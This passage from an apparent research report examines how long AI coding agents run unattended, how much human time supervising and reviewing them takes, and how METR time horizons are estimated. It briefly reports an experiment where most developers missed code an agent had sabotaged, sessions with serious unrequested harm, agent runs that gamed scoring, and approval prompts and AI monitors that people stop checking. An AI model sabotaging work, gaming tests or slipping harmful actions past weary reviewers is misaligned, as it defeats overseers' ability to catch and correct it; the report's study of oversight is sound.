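These gaps combine interaction time with wait time. The user may be reading the result and writing a better instruction, which is interaction time, or may be asleep or unaware that the agent has stopped, which is wait time. A message log records only the length of the gap, so researchers cannot use it to separate the two as Cummings and Mitchell did.

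The user may also be busy with another agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. They also added up how long each person's agents ran in a day. On June 11, 2026, the total was 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee who used Codex. For employees at the 99th percentile, it had recently reached about 71 hours a day.

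Olsen and Wood's method of counting active machines gives a fan-out of about 3, around the clock, for 71 hours of work in a day. The median employee's 2.5 hours, spread over an eight-hour working day, gives only about 0.3. This low figure does not mean the employee could manage only one agent, because office workers have meetings and other work, while people in the robot races had nothing else to do. The running times are also approximate, because Johnston and colleagues included gaps of up to 30 minutes, when an agent may have been waiting for its user.

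### Approving actions and interrupting turns

At the time of Anthropic's first study, users had to approve each of Claude Code's actions unless they changed the settings. Someone who has to approve every action cannot leave, so the agent's neglect time is at most the time between requests, however capable the agent is. Similarly, Urbie's operator could not look away from the robot.

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The two groups also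 differ because people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users granted 97% of the agent's requests for approval, so most requests did not change what the agent did. But users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. If the approved actions were all harmless, the requests were mostly false alarms in Elara and colleagues' sense and took up users' attention needlessly.

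But a high approval rate does not show that the actions were harmless. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code and may have taken less care than they would at work. Even so, the decline suggests that people stop reading the requests.

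In August 2026, Anthropic began running most new Claude Code sessions in a mode where a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The rate of automatic approval has therefore become a poor measure of trust, because it now includes users who never thought about the setting as well as those who chose to stop approving actions.

### Why each side stops a turn

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason the work stopped. These were the most common reasons:

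| Who stopped | Reason | Share of that side's stops |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Agent | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Agent | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Agent | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| Agent | To get approval before acting | 11% |
| User | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
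| User | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| User | The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| User | The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| User | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Several of the agent's reasons for stopping suggest that its neglect time depends partly on its instructions. If the user had given it the password and a clearer request at the start, the agent might have run longer, but the first interaction would also have taken longer.

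Two studies disagree about whether agents ask for clarification more often than users interrupt them. Anthropic found that Claude Code did, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in about 4.5%. Part of the difference may be that Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted only questions asked through a special tool, not those an agent writes at the end of an ordinary reply. Neither study shows whether the agents asked at the right times.

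### Why turn length is not neglect time

Most turns end because the work is done. If an agent finishes a job in two minutes, the log shows that it could work acceptably for at least two minutes, but not how much longer it could have continued before needing help. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Averaging censored times as if each one ended in failure underestimates how long the agent can work alone.

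Suppose that 100 turns last 2 minutes each and that users interrupt 9 of them. The average turn is 2 minutes, but a better estimate of the time to an interruption uses all the running time:

running time per interruption = (100 × 2) / 9 ≈ 22 minutes

This is a standard way to estimate how long equipment lasts when most of it is still working at the end of a test. It depends on two assumptions, either of which may not hold for AI agents.

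The 22-minute estimate assumes a constant rate of interruptions, so that an agent is as likely to need interrupting in its twentieth minute as in its first. None of the turns in the example lasted more than 2 minutes, so an agent that always went wrong in its fifth minute would have produced the same log. A user who left that agent alone for 22 minutes would find that it had gone wrong every time. Even with a constant rate, a user who wanted to be 90% sure of not having to interrupt could leave the agent alone for only a little over 2 minutes.

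The estimate also assumes that the other turns ended for reasons unrelated to how well the agent was doing. But an agent may end a turn with a question because it is stuck, and the log then shows one more turn without an interruption. Short turns also tend to come from easy tasks. Suppose the 100 turns were 90 easy ones of 1 minute each, with 3 interruptions in total, and 10 hard ones of 11 minutes each, with 6. The total is still 200 minutes and 9 interruptions, but the running time per interruption is 30 minutes on the easy tasks and about 18 on the hard ones, which users would most want to leave to the agent.

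### Interruptions without failures, and failures without interruptions

Many interruptions are not failures, since the user may already have enough help or may have changed their mind about what they want. Baumann and colleagues also found that in nearly 15% of interrupted turns, the user stopped the agent after it had finished a plan and before it started on the code.

People usually complain about bad work after the agent's turn is over. Baumann and colleagues call it pushback when the user's next message corrects the agent, rejects what it did or reports that the result is broken. Pushback followed about 46% of prompts, ten times the rate of interruptions. Together, interruptions and pushback affected about half of all prompts.

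What we count therefore matters more than how we calculate. Every row in the table below uses the same 100 turns of 2 minutes, and only the definition of a needed intervention changes. The middle two rows apply Anthropic's shares to the 9 interruptions, and the last uses Baumann and colleagues' combined rate.

| What counts as a needed intervention | Number in 100 turns | Running time for each |
|---|---|---|
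| Every interruption | 9 | 22 minutes |
| Only those to correct or inform the agent, or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much | 4.4 | 45 minutes |
| Only those to correct or inform the agent | 2.9 | 69 minutes |
| Every interruption or later pushback | 50 | 4 minutes |

Even the 4-minute figure is probably too high, because an agent that finishes with a bad result went wrong some time before the end. But pushback doesn't always mean that the work was below an acceptable standard, because users sometimes push back to supply information they had left out. An AI model labelled the messages, and on a test set it agreed with people 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback.

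Baumann and colleagues' sample has limits. About 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool, and the developers were early users of it. The published logs might also leave out sessions in which someone gave up on the agent's work completely, which would hide some of the worst failures.

An interruption also requires someone to be watching. If an agent fails while its user is at lunch, the log shows a long turn with no interruptions. Anthropic found that new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users 9%. If turns lasted 2 minutes for both groups, the same agent would seem to run for 40 minutes per interruption with new users but only 22 with experienced ones. People may also watch less often when the work is harder. Anthropic estimated that when other companies' agents used its models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks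 but only 67% on highly complex ones.

### Whether models can handle more autonomy than users grant

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One argument is that the longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model release. If people were leaving the same model running for longer than before, they could presumably have done so earlier. The other argument is that between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

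The steady growth suggests that something besides new models lengthened the turns, but that could have been bigger tasks or slower tests. Anthropic did not report the quality of the work in the longest turns. Jellyfish Research found a less steady pattern in the spring of 2026. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after the model's release, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range.

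The staff figures are better evidence because they include success as well as interventions. But the number of interventions in a session depends on its length, and Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded. The models also improved during those months. If better models explain the change, the staff's use of them may have kept pace with their ability, leaving none of it unused.

The short median turn does not support the claim either, since an agent that finishes a small job in 45 seconds didn't need more time. Anthropic also compares its longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with a capability test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It cautions that the 42 minutes are the agent's running time, while the five hours are a person's working time.

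The claim is probably right about approving actions one by one. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic found no sign that removing the approval requests made things worse. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those checked by a second AI system. However, flagged sessions are not typical, and the agents running without manual approval were still being checked by the second system.

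It is much less clear that people could leave agents alone for longer and get equally good work. At today's turn lengths, users in the published logs already push back after nearly half of their prompts. To test this properly, researchers would set the time between check-ins at random and then judge the work, in experiments similar to those of Crandall and colleagues.

### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

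California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The public records span years, and people used them to rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement, which is the same kind of measure as an AI agent's running time per interruption.

Critics, including some of the companies that filed the reports, found these rankings misleading. A car on quiet suburban roads needs less help than the same car in a crowded city center. Cautious drivers take over more often than relaxed ones, and each company had to decide for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. The rankings also rewarded companies whose drivers waited longer to take over, which is a bad habit to encourage in test drivers.

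The reports also left out some of the driving. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California*, companies logged more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. They did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under deployment permits, which companies need to offer cars for public use.

The California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with measures that would give "a more precise picture" of events that matter for safety. According to the California State Assembly (2026), the department adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, the most significant change since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. Companies will report system failures, hard braking, immobilized vehicles and miles traveled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and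 Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some rules took effect immediately, and the department is phasing in the rest.

Counts of how often a car brakes hard or gets stuck depend less on how cautious the test driver is, because these events can happen whether or not anyone is ready to take over. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be the number of times per hour of running time that it deletes data, breaks a working program or sends a password to the wrong place.

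## Studies of the human time that AI agents take

An agent that works alone for half an hour saves its user very little time if the user then needs half an hour to check the result. Message logs do not show how long checking takes, so researchers have watched developers at work, interviewed them and given them timed tasks.

### What the supervisor of an agent does

Each of Olsen and Wood's four components of interaction time has an equivalent with AI agents. Monitoring and selection means noticing that an agent has finished, got stuck or asked a question. Context switching means recalling that agent's task and its progress so far. Problem solving means reviewing its work and deciding what to correct. Command expression means writing the initial brief or a follow-up instruction.

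For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, and found problems with the first two components. People came back to an agent and found that it had been waiting for an answer. One interviewee, after concentrating on a second agent, could neither remember nor find the instructions given to the first.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied the whole process of supervising agents in *The Work Behind Delegation*. They watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise. Based on this, they expanded Sheridan's five stages of supervision (plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn) to seven. The last column of the table below sorts the stages by the terms from robot research.

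| Stage | What the developer does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and success criteria | Interaction time |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work | Interaction time, while the agent stays active |
| Wait | Does something else | Neglect time |
| Review | Checks the finished work | Interaction time |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Interaction time |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the work by hand | Interaction time |
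| Update Assets | Writes down lessons for the agent to use in later tasks | Interaction time, spread over those tasks |

Sheridan treated teaching as a separate step after planning, because someone had to translate the plan into commands. An agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language, so the plan is also the first instruction. Sheridan also counted assessing results as part of monitoring, but the developers saw it as a separate stage. One developer said that some gaps between intention and result become visible only in review.

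Manual Fix puts a rough limit on the time small corrections take, since developers make them by hand when explaining them would take longer. Time spent on Update Assets can be recovered on later tasks. If someone spends 20 minutes writing instructions that save 2 minutes on every later task, they recover the time after ten tasks. Olsen and Goodrich's argument for counting the hours spent reprogramming a robot also applies to the time spent writing these instructions.

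Park and colleagues did not time the stages. They had also shown the developers Sheridan's framework before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced the result. They used their seven stages to sort comments from programming forums on Reddit as well. In a sample of 30 threads, 366 of 1,114 relevant quotations were about reviewing and 73 were about monitoring. Developers may not talk most about what takes them longest, but the finding fits with other reasons to expect review to take up a lot of their time.

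### Why checking finished work has to count

Strictly speaking, checking good work is not interaction time, because it does not bring performance back up. But the supervisor cannot know whether the work is good without checking it. A glance at the map was usually enough to check on a robot that had to reach a target, while checking a program may mean reading the code, running tests and trying out the new feature.

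Leaving the time spent checking an agent's work out of interaction time can make the agent look far more independent than it is. Suppose a developer briefs an agent for 4 minutes, the agent runs for 30, and the developer checks the result for 6. The fan-out is 30/4 + 1 = 8.5 if only the briefing counts as interaction time, but 30/10 + 1 = 4 if the check counts too.

Review is also the part most likely to grow as agents do longer tasks. A short request can start a large job, but a larger result takes longer to check. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, agents wrote between 34 and 47 tokens a second (a token is about three quarters of a word). Long and colleagues compare this with an average adult reading speed of about 5 tokens a second, so the agents wrote six to nine times as fast as people read. The difference over a whole turn is smaller, because agents spend much of their time running tools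 and people don't need to read everything they write.

Reviewers can save time by reading less, but they may then miss problems. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged the code, most often because they had barely reviewed it. Their measured interaction time would have been short, but only because they had not reviewed the code properly.

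The volume of code makes this temptation stronger. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Reading every line at the same speed would have taken eight times as long, so people must have read faster, skipped more or left some of the checking to software. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, although others at METR disagree.

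### Human checking in deployed systems

Outside programming, many organizations deliberately limit how long agents run unattended. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. They found that 68% of the systems take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate them. Even the interviewed teams whose agents served outside customers usually had a human expert make the final check.

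The builders chose these limits to keep their systems reliable, so the 10-step figure is evidence of how much checking they wanted, not of how long the agents could have continued. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. The researchers also counted steps instead of minutes, and ten steps might take an agent two minutes and a reviewer twenty, or the other way round.

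Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond without causing problems, and 15 of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background. As long as these users can do something else while the agent works, its speed matters less than the time they spend checking.

### Timing developers

METR's randomized trial in early 2025 is the best-known attempt to measure how AI tools affect programming time. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). Screen recordings helped explain the slowdown. The developers spent less time writing code themselves, but writing prompts and reviewing the AI's output took more time than this saved.

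Those tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown is only of historical interest. The trial's second finding is still useful: the developers thought that AI was making them faster. On average, they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points, as METR (2026) notes in a report on a later survey. Estimates of interaction time based on asking people how long they spend on their agents are therefore likely to have large errors.

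METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no change. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

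Some developers also found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was busy. The total time for a task does not show how much of it the developer spent attending to the agent and how much they spent neglecting it. For example, a developer might attend to an hour-long task for 15 minutes and neglect it for the other 45.

A method that uses transcripts comes closer to measuring the human time that agents take. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. A window counted only once, even if the person was directing several agents during it.

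This avoids counting the same minutes twice, but it measures review time poorly. A message that takes 20 seconds to type counts as ten minutes, and half an hour of silent reading may count as nothing. In one transcript, a staff member used two messages to have an agent evaluate 23 software tools, which an AI model estimated would have taken a person about 13 hours. The transcript does not record how long the staff member then spent reading the evaluation.

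### An experiment with several agents at once

Long and colleagues also ran an experiment with ParallelPilot, a tool they built to help with most parts of an interaction, but not the review. It works out which tasks can run side by side, keeps a summary of what each agent has done, and makes an agent's dashboard card blink when the agent needs attention.

Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, each worked on two small software projects. Each project had six tickets (short descriptions of a change to make) and a 20-minute limit. The developers used ParallelPilot for one project and only the programming assistant GitHub Copilot for the other, and the researchers varied the order.

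| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Inverting the rates in the second row gives about 3.7 minutes of a developer's time per ticket without the tool and 2.2 minutes with it. Like Olsen and Wood's interaction effort, these figures include any time the developer spent waiting. The agents were the same in both cases, so better support for noticing problems and recovering context can reduce interaction time.

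However, these times underestimate how long developers would spend on real work, because they did not have to review or merge any code. The researchers checked that the completed tickets matched actual changes. The 20-minute limit also gave developers little time to forget what an agent was doing. Because the tool combined several features, it is unclear from the experiment which of them helped.

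With the tool, developers noticed much sooner that an agent needed them, but they did not feel significantly better at correcting it (last row of the table). Some said they knew less about the code than when they had kept track of the agents themselves. These developers may need longer to make a difficult correction, so a tool that shortens routine interactions could lengthen the rare serious ones.

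### Questions that compete for one person

People have to answer their agents' questions one at a time, however quickly they notice them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this limit mathematically, dividing time into equal periods. In each period, the person is available with a fixed probability and can answer at most one question. Every agent lacks one piece of information, and in each period it can either search existing records for that information or do a unit of other work. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working while it waits. Delays, searches, notifications and answers all carry penalties, and the aim is to minimize the total.

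In the model, an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking the person sooner, but the person then has to answer more often.

In one of the model's examples, the records contain the answer half the time, and a single search shows whether they do. The person is available in half of all periods. A search costs 0.1, and each period of delay, each notification and each answer costs 1. An agent that asks first also searches if the person turns out to be busy, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer. The expected total costs are:

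| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The better choice changes because an agent cannot search and work in the same period, so searching first postpones its other work. If the search succeeds, as it does half the time, the work takes an extra period. If the search fails, the agent can do the work while it waits for the person, which adds no delay. The unit of work therefore adds 0.5 periods to the expected delay of searching first.

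An agent that asks first can do other work while the person is answering. One unit of other work delays the agent only if the person is busy and the search then succeeds. This happens a quarter of the time, so the work adds 0.25 units of delay on average. An agent with no other work should search first, and the person then has to answer in 50% of cases. If the agent has one unit of other work, it should ask first, which raises the share of cases the person has to answer to 75%.

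The difference in cost is small and depends on the numbers chosen. If a notification cost 1.2 instead of 1, searching first would cost less in both rows. But the effect on the person's workload was common. When the researchers tried a wider range of settings with repeated searches, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings.

This matters for neglect time because an agent can carry on alone with work that doesn't depend on the missing answer. An agent with more of this work can keep going for longer and still take up more of the person's attention. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses that attention.

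When several agents share one person, each answer to one agent delays the others. The researchers tested this with language-model agents that each had to choose a supplier, and a simulated person who always answered correctly. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, agents that considered only their own costs asked one question per task. A policy that took the other agents' delays into account asked three questions for every four tasks and lowered the total cost by 11% on average. The policy saved little or nothing when the person was always available.

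The model leaves out most of the interaction time that developers describe. An answer takes one period however many agents the person is managing, so recovering the context takes no extra time. A task is finished as soon as the agent has the information it needs and has done the work, so no time is spent on review.

### A fan-out for coding agents

In the earlier example, an agent ran for 30 minutes and needed 10 minutes of briefing and review, which gives a fan-out of 4. If each agent stops while the developer attends to it, three are running at any moment.

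Longer runs help less than they seem to, because the review grows with the work. Suppose briefing always takes 4 minutes, and every 5 minutes of running produces enough output for 1 minute of review:

| Running time | Briefing | Review | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 4.0 |
| 60 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 minutes | 4.8 |
| 120 minutes | 4 minutes | 24 minutes | 5.3 |

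If an agent runs four times as long, the developer can manage only one more agent. Fan-out cannot exceed 6 however long the agent runs, because review alone takes a fifth of the running time. Raising that limit requires faster review, for example through better tests or clearer summaries.

Most people run fewer than four agents at once, although the available figures measure different things:

| People | Measure | Agents at once |
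|---|---|---|
| 14 people interviewed by Long and colleagues | Most common number | 3 |
| 16 developers in their experiment | Average of each person's highest number | 2.31, or 3.25 with the tool |
| Six of the METR staff | Average while at least one was active | 1.05 to 1.52 |
| The seventh | Average while at least one was active | 2.32 |

Figures for OpenAI's Codex vary even more. *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, a summary of Johnston and colleagues' study, reports that 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organizations never ran two agents at once during the week studied. Johnston and colleagues found that only 10.7% of OpenAI's own staff ran a single agent at a time, while 28.6% ran five or more.

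The numbers are low partly because a fan-out of 4 leaves the developer no time for anything else. In the example, a developer who can spend half the day supervising agents can run two. Even a developer with no other duties might run only two, to stay below the 70% limit on busy time that Cummings and Mitchell cite.

Most agents also run for much less than 30 minutes. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median turn was 38 seconds and the median wait was 1.4 minutes, which would give a fan-out of only about 1.5 if the whole wait were interaction time. This may be why many people don't run a second agent, since the first finishes before they have briefed another.

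The work may not divide into enough separate parts. Each project in the ParallelPilot experiment had six tickets. Two changed the same file and a third depended on the result of a fourth, so developers could start only four at once without risking a conflict. One interviewee had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

Counts of running agents also leave out those waiting for review. The METR staff member who averaged 2.32 agents often had more than ten sessions open. This person wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, and agents then sometimes ran for one to three hours or more. By METR's measure, this person spent over 11 hours a day working with Claude Code, compared with about 1 to 4 hours for the others, so running more agents took up more of the day.

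OpenAI's staff may run more agents because they assign longer tasks, have better tools for checking the results, or check less. The number of running agents would be the same in each case, so telling these explanations apart would require timing the reviews and testing how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

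## Capability tests and the clock they use

Logs from ordinary work show how long people leave AI agents alone, which may be more or less than the agents can handle. In capability tests, an agent works on a task without supervision or help and either passes or fails. The best-known measure from these tests is the **time horizon**, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

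### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, which also ran the developer trials, introduced the measure in March 2025. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals from these fields to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

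Each agent then makes six separate attempts at every task, up to a limit on time and output. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs that gamed the scoring. METR plots success against task length and fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^β)

The chance of success is one half when the task is as long as the horizon, and β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer.

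An agent with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR timed were also new to each task, much like recent hires. Professionals working on projects they know would probably be faster, so METR thinks its task lengths are likely overestimates.

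### The latest estimate and its uncertainty

METR's most recent figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, down from about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

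METR needed new tasks because the best models could already do most of the old ones. The set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. With so few long tasks, the results for strong models were very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set were unreliable.

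The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR moved to the larger task set and new testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

Errors in the human times matter just as much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon would then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of improvement is better established than the horizon of any one model, which a supervisor needs to decide what to hand over.

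### Work that is hard to score

The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

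Real work also seems to be harder than test tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from general capability scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

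Those ratios compare real work with extrapolations, so they do not show how far off METR's own measurements would be. But METR had found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. The horizon for a messy project is therefore probably shorter than the published one, though nobody can yet say by how much.

### Success curves and neglect curves

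A success curve looks much like a neglect curve. Both start high and fall, and both give a time at the point where they cross a chosen level. Asking for 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon, just as raising the performance threshold shortens neglect time. But the two curves plot different things:

| | Neglect curve | Success curve |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Time since a person last attended to the machine | Time a skilled person would need for the task |
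| Vertical axis | Average performance at that moment | Share of whole tasks completed |
| Further to the right | The same job, later on | A different, longer task |
| Supervisor | Leaves and later returns | None |

The closest equivalent to a time horizon in robot research is Olsen and Wood's attempt to time robots in a maze with no user present. Like that test, a time horizon keeps nervous supervisors from shortening the result, but it also leaves out any help a supervisor would give.

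Suppose an agent does 95% of a 27-hour task correctly and then makes one mistake, which a supervisor might correct in five minutes. Another agent misreads the same task at the start and produces nothing usable. Each result is scored as one failure. A time horizon therefore contains no information about interaction time, which is half of neglect tolerance. It also does not show when the work went wrong, so readers cannot tell how long the agent's performance stayed acceptable.

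### The half-life model

If a success curve had a simple enough shape, a supervisor could use one published horizon to work out the chance of success at any task length. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed such a shape. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as for a radioactive substance:

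chance of success = 0.5^(task length / horizon)

Ord reasons that a task consists of steps, failing any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps. The model works even if the steps differ in length or difficulty.

The next table applies the model to a 27-hour horizon. The last column instead uses METR's type of curve, with the steepness that fits GPT-5's published results.

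| Chance of success | Task length, half-life model | Task length, curve as steep as GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

On either curve, a supervisor who wants 99% reliability has to give up nearly all of the 27 hours. The bottom row is an extrapolation because METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

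The columns differ because GPT-5 did not fit the half-life model. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The half-life model would have predicted 44 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's earlier o3 had figures of 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, compared with a predicted 30 minutes at 80%. Both agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and their success fell more slowly as tasks got longer. Using the half-life model to choose tasks that GPT-5 had an 80% chance of completing would have led to tasks that were too long.

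### Falling risk or mixed tasks

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a constant failure rate. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty for the AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose fairly steadily with task length outside that range. In the half-life model, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 98% of 2-minute tasks but only 71% of 30-minute ones, whereas their result suggests that the two rates should be close.

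*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton fitted curves in which the failure rate can change. Their shape parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when it falls. Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In 2026, Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on.

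If that were true, an agent that had survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. But Zhao proves that success curves like these cannot show that the risk falls during a task, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The combined curve has a 50% horizon of about 3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, compared with 3.1 for a single half-life. The curve falls quickly while the agent is failing the hard tasks, then slowly once mostly easy ones are left. Zhao shows that the same curve could even come from tasks in which the risk of failure rises.

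Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish these explanations. If tasks of the same length were equally difficult, an agent with a 50% success rate would succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. If it always succeeded at half of them and always failed at the rest, it would succeed twice in a row half the time. METR's data are closer to the second pattern. In 83% of cases, all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

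Zhao reanalyzed METR's data using the repeated attempts and found no evidence that risk falls during a task. For some of the strongest models, the results suggested that it rises. This interpretation assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than the same work given as a short task, so Zhao tested that assumption separately.

The test used 100 chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step depends on the previous result. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted each chain eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the chain had 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions seemed to cause the largest part of the drop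 in both models.

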